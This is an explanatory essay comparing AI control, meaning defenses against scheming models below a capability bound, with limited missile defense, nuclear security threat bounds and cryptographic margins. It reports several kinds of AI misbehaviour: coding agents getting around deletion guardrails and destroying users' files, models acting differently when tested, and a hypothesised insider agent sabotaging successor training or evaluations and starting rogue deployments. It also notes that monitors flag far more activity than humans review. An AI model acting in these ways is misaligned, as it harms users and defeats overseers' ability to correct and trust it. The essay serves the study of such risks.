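# AI Control and Limited Missile Defense: Is It Sound to Defend Against a Bounded Adversary?

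## What AI control and limited missile defense each assume

AI control is an approach to AI safety that seeks safety even if a model is trying to subvert its safeguards. Developers who take this approach suppose that training may have failed to give the model the right goals, and they ask whether the safeguards would hold anyway. This can only work while the model's abilities stay below some limit. Limited missile defense also depends on the attack being limited. It is meant to stop a few relatively simple missiles, and its designers accept that a full attack by a major power would get through.

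The set of adversaries that a defense must withstand is its *assumed class*, and the *bound* is the limit on those adversaries' ability, number or resources. Other fields also set bounds. Nuclear regulators write a *design basis threat*, the official description of the attackers a nuclear site must be able to repel, and cryptographers state how much computing power an attacker may have before a cipher stops being safe. Every such bound excludes some adversaries, and the question is when that is sound engineering and when it is false comfort. No published author appears to have compared AI control with limited missile defense at length, so the analogy still has to be tested, and there is no reason to expect it to hold everywhere.

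### Scheming models and the control approach

The adversary in AI control is a *scheming model*, one that hides goals its developers would reject and acts strategically to advance them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes such a model as misaligned (its objectives differ from the ones its developers intended), covert (it conceals its objectives and abilities from the people overseeing it) and strategic (it carries out plans of several steps). A model that makes an honest mistake or openly refuses an order is not scheming. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) had reserved the word for a strategy that a model might adopt during training. The wider sense suits AI control better, because a developer worried about sabotage has little reason to care when the model acquired its goals.

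So far, the known cases outside the laboratory are mostly small. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on a user's behalf) that got around guardrails against deleting files, causing people to lose important files. Worse cases are worth planning for because nobody can reliably tell a scheming model from a well-behaved one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard alignment tests recently failed to separate models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests and changing their behavior to suit them.

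Most work on the problem is called alignment and tries to stop models from acquiring bad goals. *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* contrasts this with the agenda of the research group Redwood Research, which aims for safety even when a model is actively misaligned, relying on the model being unable to subvert its overseers.

In AI control, an *untrusted model* is one capable enough to be dangerous whose goals nobody has verified. A *trusted model* is one that developers judge safe, often because they think it is too weak to be a dangerous schemer, and otherwise because they understand it well enough to rule the danger out. A *control protocol* is the set of rules and checks under which developers let an untrusted model work. A *red team* is the people or systems that play the adversary in a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper,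 Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open research problem how people and weaker, relatively trusted systems can together watch over smarter untrusted ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) treats the risk of losing control of an AI system as depending on the system's capabilities, its propensity to use them against human intentions, and the environment in which people have deployed it. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach (such as the internet or cloud computers), and what it has permission to do. A developer following the control approach assumes throughout that the propensity is as bad as it could be and that the capabilities are limited, and tries to change the environment.

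Control is one of several ways to argue that a model is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might use in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the restrictions around the model would prevent it from causing one, even if it pursued its best available strategy. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could do great harm but won't. A deference argument relies on the word of AI advisers whom people have reason to believe.

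Most of these have a counterpart among missiles. A country with no missile that can reach the United States is a case of inability. Britain has nuclear missiles that could reach the United States, which builds no defense against them because it trusts Britain. Limited missile defense covers the countries between these two cases. Clymer and colleagues give control a similar middle role, expecting developers to rely first on inability, then on control as models grow stronger, and later on trustworthiness. Control therefore assumes models that are capable enough to need control measures but not capable enough to defeat them.

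A ceiling on an adversary's ability has to be defined for a particular harm, because the same adversary may be able to cause one harm but not another. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, studied the agents that AI companies were using internally in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust.

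Proponents present control as a defense against some AIs, not every possible one. *The Case Against AI Control Research* quotes a passage in which they speak of "early transformatively useful AIs". Bengio and colleagues called the field "nascent" in February 2026.

### How an intercontinental missile flies

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a ballistic missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. A rocket carries its warhead into space, and the warhead then mostly coasts. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the flight from North Korea to Boston at about 11,000 kilometers and 40 minutes. The flight has three phases, and each gives the defender a different chance to stop the attack.

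The *boost phase* is the three to five minutes when the rocket engines are burning. The bright exhaust is easy to see, but an interceptor (a rocket carrying a device that disables the target) has to be close by to arrive in time. Proposals for this phase would put interceptors on drones or aircraft near the launch site, or in orbit.

The *midcourse phase* begins when the last engine stops and lasts roughly 20 to 30 minutes on these routes. The warhead travels through space along with whatever else the missile has released, including spent parts and pieces of insulation. Light objects keep pace with heavy ones because there is no air to slow them down, so this phase is well suited to decoys. A decoy is one kind of *countermeasure*, which is anything an attacker adds or does to defeat a defense. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system now deployed to protect the continental United States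 from ICBMs, works in this phase, with interceptors in Alaska and California. In 2020, the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the American program, proposed adding the ship-based Aegis system as a backup to Ground-based Midcourse Defense.

In the *terminal phase*, which lasts less than a minute, the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers and air resistance begins to slow it. Terminal interceptors must be based very near what they protect. The Army has a terminal system, THAAD, for shorter-range missiles, and some have proposed upgrading it to intercept ICBM warheads, which are much faster.

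Defenders can try to intercept missiles in more than one phase of flight, so that a later layer catches what an earlier one missed. The share of attacking missiles that get past the whole defense is its *leakage rate*.

The legal history of the term "limited" began with a treaty in 1972, and in 2016 Congress removed the word from its description of the threat. Its core meaning comes from the National Missile Defense Act of 1999. According to the American Physical Society, people understood a limited attack to mean either an attack by a country such as North Korea, Iran or Iraq, whose missiles would be few and fairly crude, or an accidental or unauthorized launch of one or a few Russian or Chinese missiles. The bound therefore describes the attack more than the attacker, since it includes a stray Russian missile but not a planned Russian war.

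The physicists considered a narrower threat in their own analysis. They asked what it would take to stop a single North Korean ICBM, or ten launched in rapid succession, and they left out multiple, maneuvering and glider-like warheads. North Korea has already tested maneuvering and glider-like warheads on medium-range missiles, though not on an ICBM, so the country used to define the limited threat is developing weapons that would exceed it.

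Current policy is still concerned first with small attacks. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* describes the opening phase of Golden Dome, the new American air and missile defense program, as focused on deterring a strike meant to kill the country's leaders and a limited attack by a rogue nation. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) names the same two dangers. A strike on the leadership could well come from a major power but might need only a few missiles.

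### The two side by side

Missile defenders and AI developers both have to test their defenses without a real attack. Missile defenders fire interceptors at their own target missiles, and they also test the ground-based parts of the system. The first large Golden Dome tests were mainly ground tests, focused on command systems, software and the links from sensors to weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Such tests can show that the parts of a defense work together, but they reveal much less about how it would fare against an opponent who is trying to beat it. AI developers use red teams, which do try to beat the defense, although Casper and colleagues caution that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

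| | AI control | Limited missile defense |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary | A model that may be scheming against its developers | A state with a small missile force, such as North Korea, or a stray launch by Russia or China |
| What the bound limits | What the model can do under the restrictions around it | The number and sophistication of the missiles |
| How defenders test | Red teams play the part of the model | Flight tests against target missiles, and trials of software and command systems |
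| What lies beyond the bound | Models able to defeat the safeguards | The full Russian or Chinese force, with maneuvering warheads, hypersonic gliders and weapons that avoid the defense altogether |

The entries on the bound differ in how they can be measured. Intelligence agencies can try to count an adversary's missiles, but a model's ability has no comparable unit. One common proxy is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But a model with a long time horizon on programming tasks may not be equally good at deceiving its overseers.

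A larger difference is that an AI developer trains the model it guards against, whereas the United States does not build North Korea's missiles. In some respects this is a great advantage. The developer can test the actual model thousands of times, though the model may notice that it is being tested. The developer also chooses what the model can access and what it is allowed to do. It can even decline to train a stronger model, which is roughly as if the United States could decide each year how many missiles North Korea may own. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the most consequential decisions at AI companies, such as whether to deploy a model.

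North Korea's arsenal grows against American wishes, but an AI developer wants stronger models and pays to build them. The developer also uses those models inside the company, and Pistillo and colleagues compare a misaligned agent in that position to a disloyal insider. North Korean engineers do not maintain American radars, whereas Claude models write more than 90 percent of the code that goes into the codebase of Anthropic, the AI company that develops them. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development work led by Claude models rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent between February and August 2026.

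An insider in that position could tamper with the bound. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent might influence the training of a more capable successor to make it misaligned too, or sabotage the evaluations the developer uses to assess the successor. People could in principle catch this by reading records of the agents' actions, but Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 of those records a week, and people review about 50.

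## What it means to design against a bounded adversary

A claim that a defense works up to some bound covers every adversary within that bound. Let A be the assumed class of adversaries, and for each adversary a in A, let p(a) be the chance that the defense fails when a chooses its best attack. The defense *holds* for A at level ε if p(a) is below ε for every a in A. Nobody can check such a claim unless it specifies both A and ε. For example, "Against up to five simple missiles, the chance that any gets through is below 10 percent" specifies both, while "The system is 90 percent effective" leaves the attack unspecified.

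### Bounds, averages, forecasts and margins

The words "for every a" distinguish this kind of claim from one about average reliability. Suppose attackers come in a hundred equally common types, and a defense always stops ninety-nine of them and never stops the last. It fails only 1 percent of the time on average, but by the definition above it doesn't hold at any useful level, because one member of the class always beats it. Average reliability is good enough for a roof, because where rain falls doesn't depend on where the roof is weak. But a human attacker will look for the weak spot and try to become the hundredth type. Similarly, an unreliable AI model makes mistakes at some rate across all its work, while a scheming model could behave well for months and act only where the checks are weakest.

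A bound is also a design decision, not a forecast. Deciding to build a defense against fifty ICBMs may be unwise, but it can't turn out false the way the forecast "North Korea will have fewer than fifty ICBMs in 2035" can. People easily confuse the two because a designer usually chooses the bound with a forecast in mind, and years later the specification includes the bound but not the forecast. The adversary can then outgrow the bound while the defense still meets its specification.

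A safety margin is the gap between the strongest adversary the defense can withstand and the strongest one that anybody expects. If a bridge can carry 40 tonnes and the heaviest truck on the road weighs 20, the margin is a factor of two. It covers mistakes in weighing and some increase in truck weight, but it can disappear if trucks keep getting heavier and the bridge stays the same.

A bound on an adversary can be stipulated, measured, or enforced. Someone with authority can stipulate a bound, as Congress did when it wrote "limited" into missile defense law in 1999. This determines what the builders must build but provides no information about the enemy. A measured bound rests on evidence of what adversaries can do, such as a count of missiles or the results of tests on a model. An enforced bound holds because someone acts to keep the adversary inside it, for example by treaty. In practice,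 most bounds are mixtures of these. If an AI developer writes that its model could not disable a certain safeguard, it may have assumed this, tested it, or removed the access the model would need. Readers can't tell which from the sentence alone, so they may treat a stipulated bound as a measured one.

### The risk that lies outside

Even a perfect proof that a defense holds for its class leaves open what happens when the attacker comes from outside it. The overall risk depends on both cases:

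total risk = P(inside) × failure rate inside + P(outside) × failure rate outside

Here P(inside) is the chance that the attacking adversary belongs to the assumed class, and P(outside) is the chance that it does not. Suppose P(outside) is 0.1, and the defense fails 1 percent of the time against adversaries inside the class and 90 percent of the time against those outside it. The table shows the total risk and how three improvements would change it.

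| | Risk from inside | Risk from outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.099 |
| Defense ten times better inside | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.091 |
| P(outside) halved | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Failure rate outside halved | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 | 0.054 |

Making the defense ten times better against adversaries inside the class removes about 8 percent of the risk. Halving either the chance of meeting an adversary outside the class or the failure rate against such adversaries removes almost half. With these failure rates, adversaries outside the class account for most of the risk unless P(outside) is below about 1.1 percent. A defender who is less than 99 percent sure that the bound holds should therefore usually work first on the bound, or on limiting the damage when it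 fails.

This does not always hold. If P(outside) were one in a thousand, the total would be 0.011, and a tenfold improvement in the defense inside the bound would cut it to 0.002. Cryptographers have often been in roughly that position, so it made sense for them to concentrate on the attackers they had assumed.

Defenders tend to work on the inside term because they can measure it. A team can run a test a thousand times and see the failure rate fall as it improves the defense. Estimating P(outside) requires a judgment about the adversary's abilities, which no amount of testing the defense can settle.

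The two terms also affect each other, because a better defense gives the adversary a reason to leave the class. Suppose the tenfold improvement leads the adversary to buy decoys, which raises P(outside) from 10 to 11 percent. The total is then 0.0999, slightly worse than before the improvement.

### Cryptography: a bound with a very large margin

Cryptographers define security in much the same way. They call a cipher secure if no attacker limited to a given amount of computation can break it with more than a tiny probability. For example, if an attacker can break a cipher with a 128-bit key only by guessing the key, trying 2^80 keys gives a 2^-48 chance of finding the right one, or about one in 280 trillion. An attacker who could try all 2^128 keys would certainly succeed. Cryptographers don't claim the cipher is secure against such an attacker, and as far as anyone knows, none exists.

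Cryptographers can use a huge margin because each extra bit of key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's. A missile defender, by contrast, needs roughly twice as many interceptors to stop twice as many missiles.

RSA is one of the most widely used encryption methods. An RSA key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can read the messages. Factoring is easier than guessing a key of the same length, so RSA keys have to be longer to give the same protection. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook rates a 2,048-bit RSA key, the shortest that experts now recommend, as about as secure as a 107-bit key that can only be guessed.

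The field also measures its adversary in an unusually open way. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of numbers for anyone to factor, at first for cash prizes. The record set in 2020 was an 829-bit number. Factoring it took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) on tens of thousands of machines, according to a note by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*.

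On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of an 862-bit number. A member of the team that set the previous record in 2020 told Scientific American that factoring it should take roughly three times as much computing as the old record (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Lu's record lasted 16 days, until Weis (2026) factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude, as described in *RSA-896*. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Both men used AI agents to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

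The effect on security depends on the key's length. By Cook's estimate, a 2,048-bit key is still about ten billion times harder to break than the 862-bit number. Old 1,024-bit keys had a much smaller safety margin, and Weis thinks many organizations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break them. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind made attacks on 1,024-bit keys even cheaper, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, but longer keys remained safe.

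The size of the margin is uncertain. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key is 35 billion times as hard as the 896-bit record. Cook's figure is lower, even though it is measured from an earlier record and should therefore be higher, so the two must be using different models. Both assume that the attacker uses the best published factoring method.

A security margin based on the effort of factoring does not protect against an attacker who can forge signatures without factoring. In September 2026 Schneier described such an attack on 1,024-bit RSA. It took 1,380 core-years, about half of what factoring an 829-bit key had taken in 2020, even though the key was longer. The attack works only on signatures without the usual padding and does not reveal the private key, so Schneier considered the practical danger small.

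More serious news followed on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company to weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and are as old as the methods, so the security margins had always been smaller than public estimates implied, even without faster computers. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, so outsiders cannot work out the new margins.

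A limit on the attacker's computing power offers little protection if the attacker has a new idea. AI developers face a similar problem because they measure a model's capabilities using only the techniques their testers know.

The joint statement describes no immediate threat to the public. It says the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards several years from now but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. They could do so because cryptographers had spent years preparing a replacement for RSA before anyone broke it.

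Cryptographers also attack their own designs. AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, scrambles its input in ten or more rounds, and researchers try to break versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a better attack on a shortened version, along with one that greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, argued that this is about the best time for AI to have become good at this work, because the world is choosing its new standards now and those that survive will deserve more trust. He added that this depends on AI not undermining all the hard problems that cryptography relies on at once.

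New encryption standards don't protect messages that someone has already copied. An eavesdropper can store encrypted files today and open them when an attack becomes practical. A cipher's designers therefore have to bound what attackers will be able to do for as long as the secret matters, which may be decades for medical or military records.

### Nuclear security: a bound set by what guards can do

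A nuclear plant cannot strengthen its guard force the way a cryptographer lengthens a key. Private companies run American nuclear power plants and pay for the guards, who can stop attacks only up to a certain size. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses the plants, decides how large an attack the guards must be able to stop. Its design basis threat specifies the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons and tactics they may use. The public version describes the threat in general terms, as several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons, perhaps helped by an insider, and the details are secret.

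*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how the NRC revised its design basis threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The report explains that this threat is smaller than the largest possible attack. The NRC's threat analysts study intelligence from other agencies and screen each weapon or tactic by which groups have used it, how often, in what sort of country, and against how well-guarded a target. The commissioners then decide by majority vote. For the number of attackers, the analysts started from the size of known terrorist cells. They considered a higher number but decided against it because the authorities would be more likely to discover a bigger group before it struck, so the limit on what the plants must defend against depends partly on a prediction about police work.

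The government is responsible for defending against larger attacks. A 1967 rule excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials told GAO that the worry at the time was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The NRC also leaves defense against air attacks to the military and other federal bodies.

Critics found this hard to accept after 2001, when an attack by deliberate plane crash seemed very plausible. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (January 2014) recounts how the NRC refused to make existing plants install steel barriers against aircraft. But the NRC did require every plant to prepare to keep its fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. Since 2009, it has also required the designers of new reactors to show that fuel cooling or containment would survive the impact of a large airliner. In terms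 of the risk formula, the NRC kept the same bound and tried to lower the failure rate outside it.

GAO found the process for setting the threat generally logical and well defined, but it had doubts about industry's role. In January 2003, while the NRC's analysts were still studying the intelligence, they sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the inclusion of a violent insider. It wrote that defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first, and up to $2 million a year afterward. Some sites lacked the land to keep a large bomb at a safe distance.

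The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons, but kept the insider. The commissioners later removed two more weapons, even though the analysts had good intelligence for including them. GAO concluded that the process had created the appearance of industry influence, noting that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. It did not show that the industry had dictated anything. The Department of Energy, which guards comparable sites, had included weapons that the NRC left out.

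NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defenses were reasonable. They had deliberately consulted industry while still studying the threat, to move faster after September 11, and had since returned to doing the two in sequence. They also resisted GAO's request for explicit criteria on what a private guard force should have to stop. The NRC thought such criteria could restrict the commissioners too much, and that the commissioners had already explained their decisions in the voting record. GAO found in that record that individual commissioners had used different criteria.

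The NRC has a fair point that somebody must decide how much a private company should pay for, and GAO agreed that this was a proper job for the commissioners. But the cost of stopping a weapon doesn't affect whether attackers have it. When the NRC drops a weapon because of that cost, the attackers who would use it move from inside the class to outside it. In the worked example, if 5 percent of likely attackers moved outside the class this way and the defense against them lapsed, total risk would rise from 0.099 to about 0.144. The plants would do just as well in the NRC's mock attacks, because the mock attackers would not have the weapon either.

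GAO later recorded its recommendations as carried out. A different branch of the NRC now reviews industry comments first, and a 2007 rule explained that the "enemy" exemption covers attacks that typically only a foreign military could mount. The rule clarifies what "enemy" means more than what is reasonable. In January 2009, according to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service, a staff proposal to add to the attackers' capabilities failed when the commissioners split 2–2.

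An AI company that decides how capable a schemer its own safeguards must withstand is acting as both the NRC and the nuclear industry.

### When a bound is sound

A bound on an adversary is sound when the people relying on it have stated it, measured the adversary against it, left a margin and monitored that margin. Soundness also requires that someone be responsible for threats that exceed the bound.

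Stating a bound means specifying both the class of adversary and the failure rate in terms others can check. Cryptographers publish their bounds without weakening security because only the key is secret. The NRC has good reason to keep terrorists from learning the details of the threat it plans for, but GAO observed that this secrecy also made it hard for the agency to calm public doubts about security at the plants. Where secrecy is necessary, an outsider with clearance has to check the bound, as GAO did.

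The measurement should come from people who do not pay for the defense, which is why GAO advised keeping the threat analysts away from industry. It also needs enough evidence. Anyone with computers can try to break a challenge number, but the NRC's analysts had very little intelligence specific to nuclear plants and had to reason from attacks on other targets. Even the factoring records include only results that someone chose to announce.

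The margin has to last until the defenders can respond. In April 2003 the NRC revised the threat that plants must defend against, and it gave them until October 29, 2004 to comply, so the full response to September 11 took about three years. If an adversary's strength doubles every year, a three-year response requires at least an eightfold margin, plus more for measurement error. The right margin also depends on how much harm an attack could do. The Department of Energy plans for a stronger attacker at sites that store nuclear weapons than at sites where the worst outcome is a release of radiation, because it considers the theft or detonation of a weapon far worse.

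Watching the margin helps little unless it leads to changes. NRC analysts review the threat twice a year, but after the 2003 revision the commissioners said they expected a period without major changes, so that the plants could catch up. Old bounds can also remain because nobody notices them. The Brexit agreement of December 2020 required 1,024-bit RSA for emails containing DNA profiles, and Schneier guessed that somebody had pasted in old text without thinking. It helps to decide in advance which finding will trigger which change.

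Making a body responsible for threats beyond the bound does little good if it lacks the means to respond. GAO warned that a plant's ability to resist an attack depended on how closely the attack resembled the design basis threat, and it urged the NRC and the plants to coordinate with federal, state and local authorities for anything larger. The Department of Homeland Security began reviewing security outside the plant fences in 2005 and had completed reviews at 14 of 65 sites by that December.

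## How the limit on American missile defense was set and moved

The NRC has adjusted its bound in fairly small steps since 2001, but the bound on American missile defense has moved much further. It began as a Chinese missile force that did not yet exist, shrank to a few missiles from countries such as North Korea, grew to cover any attack by anyone, and has lately shrunk most of the way back. Changes in the enemy explain some of these moves, but cost and domestic politics mattered too.

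### A thin defense against China

On September 18, 1967, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced that the United States would build a "thin" missile defense for about $5 billion. The system, which the Pentagon named Sentinel, was meant to defend against the ICBMs China might have by the mid-1970s. McNamara thought the Chinese arsenal so rudimentary that even a thin system would be fairly reliable against it, according to a press report of the time, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*.

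McNamara deliberately left the Soviet Union out of the planned defense, although it had many more missiles than China. University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* quotes his argument that a heavy American system would leave the Soviets "strongly motivated" to add enough missiles to cancel it out. China was the adversary a defense could hope to beat, but not necessarily the one that most called for a defense.

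At least one of President Johnson's advisers told him at a White House meeting that the balance with China did not require a missile defense (*POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*, 1967). The adviser thought a thin system might still help against an accidental launch or a new nuclear state, and might give some extra protection to Minuteman, the American ICBM force. That August, Rostow reminded Johnson that the "Chinese-oriented" system would also do a good deal to protect Minuteman from a Soviet attack (*Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, 1967). An expert at the research institute RAND thought the decision was mostly diplomatic, and told Time that the United States had been "missing a card" in its dealings with Moscow (*The Missing Card*).

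According to the U.S. State Department, McNamara had advised Johnson against deploying Nike-X, the system under development, although he thought Congress might "crucify" him for opposing a full defense. The thin system looks like a compromise, with China as the publicly stated reason. The editorial *The Wrong Race* (1967) quotes McNamara's warning that pressure would develop to expand the thin system into a heavy one aimed at the Soviet Union. Within two years President Nixon had redirected the program toward defending missile silos against a Soviet strike.

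### From the Soviet Union to North Korea

A treaty limited both superpowers' missile defenses from 1972 to 2002, but it did not stop American presidents from planning larger ones. In 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a layered shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Its goal was to stop every missile, so it had no bound in the sense used here. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* (Peters 2026), which argues for a much larger defense, concedes that the country stopped far short of Reagan's goal.

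In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush scaled the program down to a plan called Global Protection Against Limited Strikes. The Cold War was ending, and a deliberate mass attack seemed less likely than a launch by a rogue Soviet commander or a smaller country. Planners aimed to stop up to about 200 warheads, roughly the load of one large Soviet submarine. They set the limit by the size of the attack, regardless of who launched it. The Clinton administration dropped the plan in 1993.

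By the time Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act in 1999, planners were thinking of far fewer missiles, mainly from North Korea, Iran or Iraq. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan the year before. The law gave no number, so the Pentagon's planners had to supply one, and they also limited the attacker's assumed skill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The CBO's Missile Defense* describes a plan to start with 20 interceptors in Alaska and expand to 100, enough to defend the country against "several tens" of ICBMs using simple countermeasures.

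President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002 and ordered a working system by 2004, saying the country urgently needed protection from missiles the same three states might field. The result was Ground-based Midcourse Defense. To meet the deadline, the Missile Defense Agency used existing designs, many of them only prototypes, and the Pentagon exempted the agency from the usual rule that a weapon must be shown to work in flight before the government buys it. The American Physical Society reports that the agency fielded most of the interceptors before their design had intercepted any target.

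Of the three countries, only North Korea has since tested an ICBM, and its first success came in July 2017. The defenders had a thirteen-year head start but used little of it to prepare for a more capable opponent. A 2012 National Academies study, which the physicists quote, found that the system was developed around an early North Korean threat "of very limited numbers and capability" and would have difficulty countering even modest improvements. The study recommended new interceptors and sensors, but the Pentagon chose to improve the existing system.

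### A limit removed from the law and kept in practice

Peters connects Congress's removal of the word "limited" in 2016 to a worsening security environment as Russia and China built more advanced weapons. But the deployed system remained small, with 44 interceptors. The Trump administration's 2019 policy review still sized the defense for states such as North Korea, and Congress soon wrote into law that the United States would rely on nuclear deterrence against the larger and more sophisticated forces of its near-peers. The Biden administration's 2022 review kept that division.

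For about eight years, then, the law set no upper limit on the threat the system was meant to counter, while the policy and the hardware did. Whether the system worked could therefore depend on which adversary one had in mind. Russia and China also had to consider what the United States might build later, and the physicists report that the program's open-endedness worried both governments.

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered a defense against missile attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". He soon renamed the project Golden Dome, and in May he said it would cost $175 billion and take three years (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*). Lamb and Grego (2025), who had both led the American Physical Society study, wrote in *Golden Dome* that the plan departed from a long-held bipartisan consensus and that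 a comprehensive system was almost certainly infeasible.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system of the kind the order called for would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit accounting for 60 percent of the total. CBO expected such a system to be able to engage a North Korean attack or a small Russian or Chinese one, but thought a full-scale attack by a major power could overwhelm it, according to DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026). CBO added that the system could engage every missile in an attack without destroying them all.

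The Pentagon estimates the cost at $185 billion over ten years. CBO suggested that the Pentagon might be planning a smaller system than the order described, or expecting other budgets to pay for part of it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has said that outside estimators misunderstand its design. But a CBO official said in August that the Pentagon had kept that design secret and refused CBO's requests for briefings.

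Guetlein gave the first public details on September 17, 2026. The first stage, against rogue states and leadership strikes, is due by 2028 and will connect existing weapons and sensors. The second, due by 2035, will depend on new technology such as directed energy. The Arms Control Association calls this the first official account of how the Pentagon would realistically carry out the order. The near-term limit is close to the one from 1999, with leadership strikes added, even though the president had asked for a defense against everyone twenty months earlier.

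The larger ambition now depends mostly on space-based interceptors. Twelve contractors have passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein told Congress in April that he would not build boost-phase interceptors if they proved unaffordable or hard to scale up. Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated in September that the program was unlikely to get its next large block of funding.

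### Whether the system meets its own bound

A defense that covers only a few simple missiles should at least stop those. The American Physical Society's study, first issued in January 2022 and revised in February 2025, used public information to test whether the American system could do so. The study looked 15 years ahead and considered attacks with one North Korean ICBM or with ten launched less than a minute apart. It modeled two missiles North Korea has already flown, the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fueled Hwasong-18.

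Besides the advanced warheads, the physicists left out Iran and all Russian and Chinese forces. They also left out weapons that bypass a defense against ICBMs, such as cruise missiles or short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast. These omissions make the defender's job easier, so a poor result would be hard to blame on an unfair test. James Wells, another leader of the study, told a seminar in May 2025 that North Korea could probably already do more than the study had assumed (VCDNP's *Strategic Missile Defence* (2025)).

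The American Physical Society concluded that the capabilities of current American systems are low and will probably stay low for the next 15 years. The society said that Ground-based Midcourse Defense may provide some protection against one or a few missiles with simple countermeasures, but it does not expect the system to be reliable against anything more.

The number of interceptors is part of what limits the defense. Operators would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead, because any one interceptor may well miss. At four apiece, 44 interceptors can cover eleven objects. Ten missiles carrying one warhead each and no decoys would use up 40 interceptors, and one missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing decoys would use up all 44. An attacker can therefore exceed that limit by adding decoys, without building another missile.

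Extra shots help only when the misses have separate causes. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting and their failures are independent, four of them will all miss one time in sixteen. But if the sensors mistake a balloon for the warhead, all four will go to the balloon.

### Why decoys work in space

Gravity gives every object at the same place the same acceleration, whatever its mass, so only air resistance can separate a light decoy from a heavy warhead. Air slows an object by an amount that does depend on mass:

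slowing = ½ × air density × speed² × drag coefficient × area ÷ mass

When a 500-kilogram warhead and a half-kilogram balloon of the same size and shape move through air at the same speed, the balloon slows a thousand times as sharply, so a radar can easily tell them apart. In space there is practically no air to slow either one, so the two coast along the same path for 20 minutes or more.

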